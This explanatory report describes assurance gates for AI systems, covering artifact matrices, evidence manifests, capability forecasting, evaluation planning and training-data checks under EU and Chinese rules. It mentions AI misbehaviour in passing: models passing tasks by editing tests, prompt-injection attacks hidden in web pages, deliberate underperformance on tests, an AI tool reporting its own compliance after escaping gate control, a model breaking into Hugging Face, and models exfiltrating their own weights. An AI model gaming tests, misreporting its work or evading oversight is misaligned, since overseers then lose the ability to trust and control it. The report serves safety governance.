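In its capability forecast, the research team expects the new model to solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks and commits to stopping training if it solves more than 60%. The review of training environments reveals a programming exercise that a model could pass by editing the tests, and the training team fixes it. Before staff can use the agent, the operations team plants 50 examples of misbehaviour in its activity logs. The monitoring system catches 48, more than the 45 needed to pass, and the team shuts the agent down in four minutes. At evaluation sign-off, the agent solves 58% of the hacking tasks. That is below the 60% limit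 but far above the forecast, so the safety panel asks the outside evaluators to concentrate on cyberattacks before it signs anything.

| Gate | Artifacts due so far, chatbot | Artifacts due so far, coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | 4 | 6 |
| Data sign-off | 5 | 9 |
| Training and internal-use review | 6 | 12 |
| Evaluation sign-off | 7 | 15 |
| Release decision | 11 | 21 |
| Post-deployment review | 12 | 24 |

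These totals leave out most of the upkeep. If every C, U, F and CF in the matrix counts as one task, the chatbot's team has 39 tasks and the agent's team has 70. Only 12 of the chatbot tasks and 24 of the agent tasks involve a new document. A schedule that listed only new documents would miss about two-thirds of each team's tasks.

Systems can also change tier between gates. Suppose the company had put the coding agent in the lowest tier and moved it up only at evaluation sign-off. Eight add-ons would be due at once, six of them overdue from earlier gates. The team could still write a containment plan, but it couldn't write a real capability forecast for a model it had already tested. It should record the forecast as missing and give the reason, as in NASA's compliance matrix. Backdating one to the design review would be worse than recording it as missing.

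### The evidence manifest

Models, prompts and tools keep changing while teams test them, so a complete package can describe an outdated version of the system. An evidence manifest guards against this by listing, for each result, the version tested, the date, the expiry date and the parts of the system the result depends on. Results need an expiry date even if the system stays the same, because attackers find new methods.

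The manifest for the coding agent might include these lines when build 211 comes up for release.

| Result | Build tested | Date | Expires | Depends on | Status for build 211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 58% of hacking tasks | 207 | 20 February | 21 May | Weights, command-line tool | Valid |
| 1% of hidden-instruction attacks succeed | 207 | 22 February | 23 May | Weights, system prompt, web filter | Stale |
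| Shutdown takes 4 minutes | 209 | 1 March | 30 May | Monitoring software | Valid |

The stale result comes from a test in which attackers hid instructions in web pages for the agent to read. The attacks worked 1% of the time, and the limit was 2%. In build 210, an engineer switched to a faster filter for stripping hidden text from web pages. The model's weights hadn't changed, so nobody thought to repeat the test.

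The manifest stores a digest of each part, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The new filter's digest doesn't match the one on record, so the gate stays closed until the team runs the test again. This time 9% of the attacks succeed. The team puts the old filter back in build 212. Its digest matches the one on record, so the February result is valid for the new build.

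Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, give a precise definition of valid evidence. A gate may accept an earlier result for a release candidate only if all of these conditions hold:

- The signature belongs to someone the policy authorises to run that check.
- The rules for the check, including its list of inputs, are the same as when it ran.
- The intended use, setting and risk tier are the same.
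- Every input on the list has the same digest as in the release candidate.
- The result is not too old. If the check ran at time t₀ and its maximum age is τ, the current time t must satisfy t ≤ t₀ + τ.
- The result is a pass.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that applies these conditions and tested it with nine kinds of faulty or manipulated evidence, such as records from an older version and results signed by the team whose work they certified. The gate stopped eight, while a simpler gate that looked only for a signed pass on each required check stopped three. Another, which released the system whenever all the scheduled checks had passed, stopped one.

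None of the gates caught a check whose input list was incomplete. Reusing a result is safe only when the list includes every input that can change it. If nobody had listed the web filter as an input to the hidden-instruction test, the February result would have looked valid for build 211.

Missing inputs are fairly common. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 code changes from 714 public machine-learning projects that record which files each step uses. Using those records to decide which results to reuse avoided 83.4% of the reruns. But after 3.3% of the changes, this method reused a step's old result even though the code or settings behind it had changed, and this affected 31% of the projects. Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence for a gate, were the most exposed. Also tracing the code that each step imports reduced these errors to 0.4% of changes and still avoided 81.6% of the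 reruns. Public projects aren't representative of what companies run, so a large developer's error rate could be quite different.

A developer can also repeat a random share ρ of the checks whose results it would otherwise reuse. A missing input that matters in n releases then escapes notice with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. If the developer repeats a tenth of the checks, the missing input has a 12% chance of going unnoticed through 20 such releases. In the replay, random repeats removed much less stale reuse than tracing imports did, so they work better as a supplement to tracing.

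### Tables from governments and researchers

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a table of 148 criteria for government AI systems. Some apply throughout a system's life, and the rest belong to one of eight stages from design to decommissioning. The agency labels 90 criteria Required and 58 Recommended. Most describe actions, such as "Define alerting requirements", rather than documents, so a department still has to decide what to show a reviewer.

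*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office, is much closer to an artifact matrix. It has four phases: pilot, managed beta (a trial with limited users), beta and live. Each phase has a main question, a list of expected evidence and a set of possible decisions. The model also has four risk tiers, R1 to R4, with a table of controls for each. For fairness, the controls range from awareness of bias at R1 to an outside audit at R4. One person is accountable for each area of work.

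CDDO also sets default pass marks. An R1 service must get at least 70% of its test tasks right and an R4 service at least 95%. The limit on unsupported claims falls from 10% at R1 to 1% at R4. These pass marks give teams clear targets, but scores depend heavily on the test questions. A team with easy questions could reach 95% with a poor system, and a service that makes safety decisions might still get one in twenty wrong. The approver needs to look at the test set as well as the score.

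Researchers have published gate tables for narrower purposes. Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah (2026), in *Five Fatal Assumptions*, propose five gates to help companies estimate how long AI projects will take. Each gate has a list of artifacts and a separate list of minimum evidence. At the evaluation gate, for example, the artifacts include a set of test questions with known answers, and the evidence includes a baseline score with its margin of error. In their invented example, the estimate for a customer-support assistant grows from 6–8 weeks to 12–16 as the gates uncover more work. But the listed delays add up to 11–14 weeks, which would make the total 17–22 unless some of the work overlapped. The researchers haven't tested the method on real projects.

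In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) cover AI that helps security analysts search a company's records. They define five stages, from an offline trial on synthetic data to AI agents that propose code changes, and match the evidence at each stage to a management decision. They also list conditions that stop a project, including missing audit logs and no way to undo a release. Stop conditions like these work as must-meet criteria and would be a good addition to any matrix. De La Cruz and colleagues present the framework as a design and don't claim to have shown that it works in daily use.

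Two other tables assess how well an organisation works. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) lists 60 statements about managing AI risk, sorted into three stages of a system's life, with columns for a score and its supporting evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a table of roles for each stage and another that grades the work as Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. The Basic column contains what experts expect of everyone, so it resembles a minimum package. The higher grades are for doing the same work better, whereas most add-ons in the matrix are new kinds of document.

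| Source | What it lists | Stages or gates | Does it vary with risk? | How it judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS | Documents | 6 reviews | Yes, by software criticality | Separate requirements for each review |
| Digital Transformation Agency | 148 criteria | 8 stages, plus the whole lifecycle | No | Leaves this to the department |
| CDDO | Evidence and controls | 4 phases | Yes, in four tiers | Numerical pass marks for each tier |
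| Soundaramourty and colleagues | Artifacts and minimum evidence | 5 gates | No | Leaves the thresholds to the project |
| De La Cruz and colleagues | Evidence and decisions | 5 stages | Only as the AI gets more access | Stop conditions |
| Dotan and colleagues | 60 statements | 3 stages | No | A score for each statement |

Neither government's table requires tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons. Both tables are for departments that use AI to provide services, and few departments train highly capable models. The add-ons in the matrix therefore come mainly from AI developers' own frameworks.

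### Why use a minimum with add-ons

A developer could instead give every team one long list, or let reviewers choose the documents for each system.

The Australian table shows the difficulty with a single list. Its labels are the same for every system, so the agency had to choose one for red-teaming, and it chose Recommended. That is reasonable for a tool that sorts letters, but an agent that can run commands on government computers should have to pass such tests. Making every item compulsory would demand too much of simple systems. The furniture shop would have to produce all 24 artifacts for its chatbot and would presumably write "not applicable" on about half of them. Reviewers who see that phrase every week may stop checking whether it is true.

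With a fixed minimum set of documents, a missing document leaves an empty cell in the matrix that someone has to explain. Choosing documents case by case lets experienced reviewers concentrate on what is unusual about a system and spares teams from writing unnecessary documents. But if the reviewers forget to ask for a security review, nothing in the package shows that it is missing. The team can also bargain over the list, probably when the launch date is close and the reviewers are under the most pressure.

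CDDO sets seven minimum commitments for every live service, including a named senior owner and completed privacy and equality assessments, and says "departments may add, not subtract". It calls all seven mandatory at every tier, but the commitment to publish a transparency record applies only from R2 upwards. Exceptions like this weaken a minimum because they can lead teams to look for others, so the minimum should include only what every system needs.

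A fixed package also makes systems easier to compare. If last year's model and this year's both have a safeguards report with the same pass criterion, a reviewer can compare the reports to see which protections have weakened. When reviewers choose the documents each time, a smaller package could mean that the system is safer or that the reviewer was less strict.

The third advantage is that staff spend their time on the riskier systems. The company with the coding agent has to write a safety case, which the shop doesn't need for its chatbot. A known minimum also lets a low-risk team stop when it has done enough. According to CDDO, the most common failure in government departments is never deploying a system because nobody is sure what "good enough" means. CDDO's scheme lets departments launch some pre-approved types of system at R1 and R2 without a special board review.

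The arrangement depends heavily on the tier. If a developer puts a dangerous system in the lowest tier, all twelve add-ons are dropped at once, which couldn't happen with a single list. The tier record is therefore reviewed at every gate, and someone other than its owner approves it. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla treat the tier as the result of a required check, with its own signed evidence. If a team claims a lower tier at release, the claim won't match that evidence and the gate stays closed.

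### Box-ticking

Critics of compliance schemes object that people learn to produce the paperwork without doing the work behind it. Dotan and colleagues warn that poor risk management can be a "misleading veneer" over harmful practices. They cite a survey in which 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy in 2022, while 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% kept a log of incidents. The scarcity of documents that can be inspected is also a reason to use a matrix, although a company can still write a hazard analysis without seriously examining the hazards.

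Automated gates don't ensure that the evidence is sound. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a paper about AI agents that keep up a relationship with the user, describes software that blocks broad scientific claims unless seven kinds of evidence are present and above set thresholds. According to the paper, the software checks the form of the evidence and the thresholds but can't establish safety or effectiveness. A digest in a manifest has the same limit, since it proves that a test ran on build 207 but not that the test was well designed.

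AI tools make the problem worse, because they can write a convincing document in seconds. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a method for building software with AI in which a separate program controls the gates, so the AI can ask to advance but can't approve its own request. In one version of the tool, the separate program lost control of the gates, the AI began to report its own compliance, and Moreira withdrew the version. Moreira presents this as a single uncontrolled observation, but it is a good reason to apply the rule about owners and approvers to AI as well. If the coding agent drafts its own safeguards report, neither the agent nor a copy of it should approve the report.

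Good pass criteria make box-ticking harder. CDDO has a four-point scale for teams' answers to assessors. "We have tested this" earns one point. To get four, a team must describe what the test showed, which control deals with it, who owns the control and when the team would revise it. Reviewers can also choose two or three artifacts at each gate, without telling the team beforehand which ones, and trace a claim back to the raw results. The capability forecast is unusually hard to fake, because later test results show whether the research team understood its model.

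A developer should also count how often reviewers at each gate send work back. If the reviewers at one gate have approved every package for two years, the teams' work may be exceptionally good, or the reviewers may not be reading closely.

A list can also discourage people from thinking about anything that isn't on it. The hazard analysis is open-ended, so a team can record a danger that has no row in the matrix, and an approver can ask for an extra artifact. But an approver who already has 21 finished documents a week before launch will be reluctant to ask for another. One remedy is to leave a blank row at the bottom of the matrix. At each gate, the approver must either fill it with something the package lacks or sign a statement that nothing is missing.

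## Design review before training or building begins

At design review, the reviewers decide whether the team can start building the system. They have nothing to test yet, so they use four documents to judge the team's plan: the system description, the tier record, the hazard and threat analysis, and the evaluation plan. The team can fix a mistake at this gate by editing a document, whereas fixing it later could require a new training run.

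### The system description and the tier record

The system description sets the system boundary, which defines what the team must assess. It lists the model, the tools the model can call, the data it can read or change, and the people who will use it. For the coding agent in the earlier example, the list would include the command line, the web browser, the customer's code and any passwords stored in that code.

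The description's wording has to be exact. The furniture shop's phrase "read-only access to customers' orders" could mean one customer's orders or everyone's, and nobody noticed the ambiguity until the security review. If the description had said "the orders of the customer in the conversation", the engineer who set up the account would have known what to build.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognises that a risk assessment should also cover other software that may use the model and the computing power available when the model runs. Teams easily overlook computing power. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 3% of attempts, a user with enough computing power for 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

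The tier record gives the starting tier and the evidence for it. Before training, that evidence is mostly indirect, such as the previous model's test results and the planned compute and tools. Under the EU code, developers must define tiers by capability, make them measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Without an unreached tier, a developer would have no further threshold to watch for.

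METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of measurable tiers. A model reaches the first tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours, and the second tier if it can do the same with problems that take 40 hours. METR wrote the document to illustrate the EU code and Californian law, and doesn't recommend it as sufficient.

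### From a harm to a test

The hazard and threat analysis lists the ways the system could cause harm, whether by accident or through misuse. For each harm, the team describes the chain of events that would lead to it, identifies an ability that the chain depends on, and chooses a test for that ability.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes this kind of reasoning for biological weapons. One pathway might look like this:

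| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Someone with little training releases a pathogen and kills many people |
| Pathway | The person plans the attack, obtains materials, does the laboratory work and releases the result |
| Ability needed | Enough practical laboratory skill, which experts think most novices lack |
| Test | Novices try harmless procedures that need similar skills, some with the model's help and some with only ordinary online resources |
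| Pass mark | Novices who use the model stay well below expert level |

The Forum uses the term "bottleneck" for an obstacle such as a lack of laboratory skill. If the model can't help novices past it, the developer has some evidence that they still can't complete the pathway. A team that started from an existing biology quiz instead might test only factual recall, and a model can score well on that without being able to coach a beginner through an experiment.

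The argument fails if the experts have chosen the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model could fail a test of inventing new biological threats and still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Attackers could also combine two models that each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at practical details. The analysis should therefore record who chose the bottleneck and why, and include more than one pathway to each serious harm.

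If a model gets past every known bottleneck, developers may add safeguards as a precaution or simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish. These simulations are expensive and take a lot of staff time, so the team should budget for one at design review if the previous model came close to passing every bottleneck.

### The evaluation plan

The evaluation plan gives each hazard a test, a pass mark and a checkpoint, the date or event when the team must run the test. It also specifies how much effort testers must make, including which tools and how many attempts the model gets, because a dangerous model can get a reassuring score if testers make little effort.

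A pass mark is worth much less if the team sets it after seeing the results. Suppose the limit on a hacking test is 60%, and that a safe model would stay below it 95% of the time and a dangerous model 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

P(pass | safe) / P(pass | dangerous) = 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5.

Suppose the team waits for the score and then sets the limit just above it. Safe and dangerous models both pass every time, so the ratio is 1 and the reviewers learn nothing from the pass, though they can still learn something from the score.

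Choosing the test after seeing the results causes a similar problem. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). A team that can decide later which test counts can report one the model passed.

Teams sometimes have good reasons to change the plan, such as finding wrong answers in a test's answer key. They should issue a new version that gives the reason for the change before they run the replacement test.

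The EU code also requires a safety margin when developers compare a model with their risk criteria. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and people bypassing the protections. In practice, the pass mark should be well below the score at which the developer thinks the model becomes dangerous.

The plan can start with low-cost tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not among the most capable, begins with preliminary evaluations of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with an earlier model can take days, while tests of specific bottlenecks can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

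### What the EU code requires during development

The safety chapter of the EU code covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its chairs say in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the legal obligations behind the chapter. A company that signs must write a safety framework for its models. The framework sets out the risk tiers, the protections required at each tier and who is responsible for managing the risks.

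The company must also choose and justify "trigger points" between full assessments, at which it runs lighter evaluations such as automated tests. The European Commission lets companies define these points by time, training compute, development stage, who has access to the model, how much compute the model uses when it runs, or what it can do in its surroundings.

In the November 2025 version of its example, METR puts a trigger point at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The developer also tests the model after each phase of post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one) and before giving it new tools, giving new teams access, or using it for important internal operations. METR leaves a blank for the developer to justify these choices.

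Testing at each doubling of training compute makes sense because capabilities tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, but it leaves long gaps late in training. If a 64-day run uses compute at a steady rate and the first test is on day 1, the later tests fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The developer doesn't have to test the model between days 32 and 64, when it is most capable. Adding a weekly test could shorten that gap.

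The code doesn't require a design review for each model. In METR's example, risk assessment starts when pre-training starts, in line with European guidelines that count a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Neither deadline is tied to the start of training, so a company could meet both and still finish its first framework too late to affect the design.

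### Forecasting capability from smaller runs

A system in the highest tier also needs a capability forecast. The research team trains several small models the same way as the planned one, gives them the same tests and extends the trend to the planned model. Percentage scores can't rise above 100, so one common method uses the odds of success, p / (1 − p), where p is the share of tasks a model solves.

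Suppose the coding agent's developer trains three small models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute, and they solve 4%, 10% and 21% of the hacking tasks. The odds of solving a task rise about 2.5 times with each tenfold increase in compute. Another tenfold increase, to the planned compute, gives odds of about 0.67, or 40% of the tasks, which was the forecast in the earlier example. The finished agent solved 58%. On this trend, that score would take roughly six times the planned compute, so the safety panel was right to look more closely.

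A trend like this can be unreliable. Small models may solve none of the hardest tasks, and developers can't tell from scores of zero when the score will start to rise. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to address this problem, which are splitting a hard task into its component skills and giving partial credit for progress. The tests may also be uninformative for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned yet. Even if developers forecast a test score correctly, nobody can yet reliably predict how a higher score will translate into real-world ability. The Forum thinks developers should treat projections of future capabilities as indicative only.

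A score far below the forecast needs investigating, as does one far above it. A low score may mean that the test is faulty or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

The EU code requires a broader forecast. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

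### Planning security before the model needs it

The other document added at design review is the containment and weight-security plan. It covers which networks and accounts the model can reach during training and testing, who can stop it, and how the developer will protect the weights from theft. The developer needs this plan well before release because an unreleased model can still do damage, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face.

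Under the EU code, a company must name the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including insiders, and account for the capabilities it expects its models to have. It may strengthen security in stages as capabilities grow. A model is exempt if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

In METR's example, the security required depends on the model's forecast tier. Before a company starts developing a model in the first cyber tier, its security should stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. For the second tier, its security should also stop sophisticated state-level attackers and prevent the model from copying its own weights out. The company should also tell government cybersecurity agencies what abilities it expects the model to have.

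METR, a nonprofit, noted in an earlier version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* that measures at the level it wanted for models that can automate AI research had not yet been developed. If a more secure computing cluster takes nine months to build, a developer that orders it only after testing the finished model must either leave a dangerous model poorly protected during that time or lock it away unused. The forecast and the security plan are therefore due at the same gate.

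### Two methods for the early stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for companies to audit their own AI products. The method is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors are employees, but they work on a separate team from the one building the product.

At scoping, the product team provides a product requirements document and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers who could be harmed and how badly. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The analysis of how the product could fail begins at the next stage, mapping, so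 a design review that used SMACTR would need the results of both stages.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented products. One is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The other is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. The analysis shows that the booth could exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling, which a team looking only for catastrophes would miss.

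Engineers who build safety-critical machines have a more formal method. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component, such as the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians. This University of York method has six stages and produces 34 safety artifacts, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system.

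At scoping, the team needs descriptions of the whole system, its surroundings and the component, as well as the system's safety requirements, which should state how much risk is acceptable. The team uses these to work out which requirements the component must meet. Those requirements can be less strict if other parts of the system provide safeguards. For example, an independent doctor might check a cancer-screening model's output, though the team has to allow for doctors who trust the model too readily. The team then writes the top claim of the safety case, that the component meets its safety requirements in the described surroundings, and the later stages have to supply the evidence for it.

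At the second stage, the team turns each requirement into something it can measure. Hawkins and colleagues start with a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. They turn this into a limit on the boxes the model draws around people in an image. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

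| Artifact in the matrix | SMACTR at scoping | AMLAS at scoping |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Product requirements | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component |
| Tier record | Severity of possible harms, as part of the social impact assessment | No direct equivalent |
| Hazard and threat analysis | Ethical review and social impact assessment | Safety requirements based on the system's hazards |
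| Evaluation plan | No direct equivalent | Acceptable level of risk, with measurable requirements at the next stage |

SMACTR is better for finding people whom the developers have forgotten, and AMLAS for deriving a pass mark from a hazard. Neither was designed for today's general-purpose models. AMLAS focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and it assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards of the larger machine that will contain the model. A coding agent may not be part of a larger machine, in which case its developer has to do that analysis too.

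### Where design reviews go wrong

A product's stated purpose can be too broad to test. If a team describes its product as "an assistant for business", the reviewers can ask for three tasks it must do well and three outside its purpose. If the team can't name them, it can't set a pass mark. The remedy is to narrow the purpose for the first release and require a new review before widening it.

A hazard may also have no matching test. The clearest sign is an empty cell in the analysis, but a familiar benchmark can be just as bad if nobody can explain how its score relates to the harm. METR's earlier example lists two public cybersecurity benchmarks for an attack on power grids that causes outages of more than a week, then warns that their scores have no clear relationship to real-world harm. In the August 2025 version, the section on harmful manipulation lists protections but has only an ellipsis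 where the developer should define the tier.

Part of the problem is a shortage of good tests. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, considers safety benchmarks for systemic risks still in development. It proposes combining them with capability triggers, so that developers assess both what a model can do and how safely it behaves. When no good test exists, the team should write "no test" in the cell and name someone to develop one. Until that test exists, the approver can limit the system's access to make the harm harder to cause.

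The intended use of a general-purpose model is a poor guide to its risk. A developer can't list every use of a model that will have millions of users, and the length of any list would mostly depend on how many uses the team could imagine.

The developer can instead assess capabilities and access. Whatever their intentions, people can't use a model to hack a bank unless it has the necessary skill or can supply one they lack. An agent can't delete a company's files unless it has access to them. The team therefore lists dangerous abilities and the tools, data, users and computing power that would let someone exploit them, then tests the combinations that matter. The EU code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, since a list of known abilities will always be incomplete.

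This approach works less well for harms that depend on the setting. A hiring model can unfairly reject good candidates without having any dangerous ability, and its developer can't check how it will treat applicants at every company that might adopt it. A company that chooses a general-purpose model for hiring knows how it will use the model, so it should hold its own design review and draw on the developer's test results.

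## Data sign-off

Mistakes in the data are expensive to fix once the reviewers have approved it for training. Deleting a file from the dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and the developer has no dependable way to remove that learning. The surest remedy is to train the model again without the file.

The reviewers need answers to five questions.

| Question | Evidence | Reason to refuse |
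|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | The source, date and method of collection for each dataset | A supplier can't say where it got its data |
| May the developer use it? | Licences, contracts, consent records and opt-outs | A licence forbids training |
| What personal or hazardous material does it contain? | Automated searches and samples checked by hand | Nobody has looked |
| What did the team remove? | The filter's rules, the number of removals and an estimate of what the filter missed | The team counted removals but not misses |
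| Did test questions leak into it? | A search for every question in the evaluation plan | The search found matches that are still there |

For a small dataset, such as the furniture shop's chat logs, the team can often answer these questions by checking everything. A company that trains on a billion web pages has to rely on samples and software.

### The datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard set of questions for documenting a dataset, grouped into seven sections. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where even simple components have a datasheet describing how they behave and what they are for.

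| Section | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, why, and who paid for it |
| Composition | What the items are, how many there are, what is missing, and whether any are confidential, offensive or about identifiable people |
| Collection | How and when the team got the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented |
| Cleaning and labelling | What the team changed or removed, and whether it kept the raw data |
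| Uses | What people have used the dataset for, and what they shouldn't use it for |
| Distribution | Who else will receive it, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions |

The question about raw data is easy to skip, but it matters a lot to a reviewer. If the team kept the raw data, the reviewer can rerun the filter and see what it removed. Otherwise, the reviewer has to rely on the team's account.

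A datasheet works best for a single dataset with a known creator. A large model's training data comes from many sources, so the team needs a datasheet for each one and another for the final mixture. According to Digital Policy Alert, a Chinese standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data requires source information for every sample, such as a web address or dataset name. The developer should also record which model version produced any AI-generated samples used in fine-tuning. If a source turns out to be unlawful or poisoned, the team can then find everything that came from it.

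It can be harder to trace whether data was used with permission than where it came from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* notes that website owners can block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. But blocking one company's crawler doesn't remove copies that somebody else collected earlier and put in a public dataset. A reviewer should therefore ask which opt-outs the developer and its data suppliers each respected.

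### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, even an open-source model, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form providers fill in, which covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning.

| Part of the form | What the provider reports |
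|---|---|
| General information | The provider, the model and any model it builds on; the types of content, their approximate size, the languages and the latest collection date |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rightsholders, and the names of other private datasets if these are publicly known |
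| Web crawling | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data |
| Other sources | Anything else, such as books it scanned or labels it paid people to write |
| Data processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |

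A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as text or video, that the provider used. Small companies can list only the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is lower.

The form is much less detailed than a datasheet, partly because the European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mixture of sources, and they report the amount of text by choosing one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have 10,000 times as much training text as another.

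The form also requires only a general description of how the provider removed illegal content. This leaves out much hazardous material, since a paper on making a virus spread more easily may be legal to publish. It has no field for how much the filters missed or whether test questions leaked into the training data.

Providers must publish the summary by the time they put the model on the EU market, which is far too late for data sign-off. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Breaking the rules can cost a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it won't check individual works.

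It still makes sense to draft the summary at data sign-off, when the team can ask suppliers about missing information. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries, and they may leave out information they can no longer find if they explain why. A developer that kept datasheets from the start wouldn't need that exception.

### China's pass rates

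China has put numbers on its checks of training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from 2024, TC260-003. The checks come in four steps:

1. Before collecting data from a source, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect data from that source.
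2. After collection, the provider samples the data again and applies the same limit.
3. The provider filters all the data with keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories), manual checks or other methods.
4. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data of each type, and at least 98% must pass.

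The standard requires the 5% limit, but the sample sizes and pass rates in the fourth step come from an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference".

The appendix sets similar checks for legal rights. An assessor checks at least 10% of the open-source datasets for compliance with their licences. For data the provider collected itself, the assessor looks for collection records on at least 1,000 items, then checks another 100 for material whose owners had prohibited its collection. The assessor also checks at least 4,000 items from the whole dataset for personal information. The check fails if even one item contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis.

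The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, and infringement of copyright or privacy. None specifically covers instructions for weapons or cyberattacks, although an assessor could perhaps count these as "endangering national security". Developers elsewhere could use the same procedure with a different list.

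Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What a sample of 4,000 can show

Suppose the people checking 4,000 documents find that exactly 96% are clean. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one random sample to another, is

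√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.6 percentage points, so the share of clean documents in the whole dataset is probably between 95.4% and 96.6%. The estimate is about as precise for a billion documents as for a million. A dataset that was only 95% clean would pass well under 1% of the time.

Rare material is a different matter. If 1 document in 10,000 contains dangerous instructions, the chance that none of them appears in the sample is

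(1 − 0.0001)^4,000 ≈ 0.67.

If a type of material occurs once in 10,000 documents, a dataset of a billion documents would contain about 100,000 examples of it, and a random sample of about 4,000 documents would miss all of them about 67% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would need to check about 30,000 documents. For material that occurs once in a million documents, they would need to check about 3 million.

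Even if the sample included one of the dangerous documents, the dataset would probably still pass, because the rule allows 160 bad documents out of 4,000 and counts a weapon recipe the same as an insult.

The rule for personal information allows no failures, so it gives more assurance. If 4,000 random items contain no violations, the rate in the whole dataset is below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. A dataset of a billion items could still contain as many as 750,000 violations.

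Checking a sample can establish a dataset's average quality, but it can't rule out rare, dangerous content. The software check covers far more of the data, but it finds only what its keywords or classifiers recognise. If the team used the same keywords to filter the data, the check will also miss whatever the filter missed.

### Evidence that a hazard filter works

For systems in the highest tier, the matrix therefore requires separate evidence about hazardous content. The most important number is the filter's recall, which is the share of all hazardous documents that it catches. A team can't calculate recall from the number of documents removed, because it doesn't know how many hazardous documents the data originally contained.

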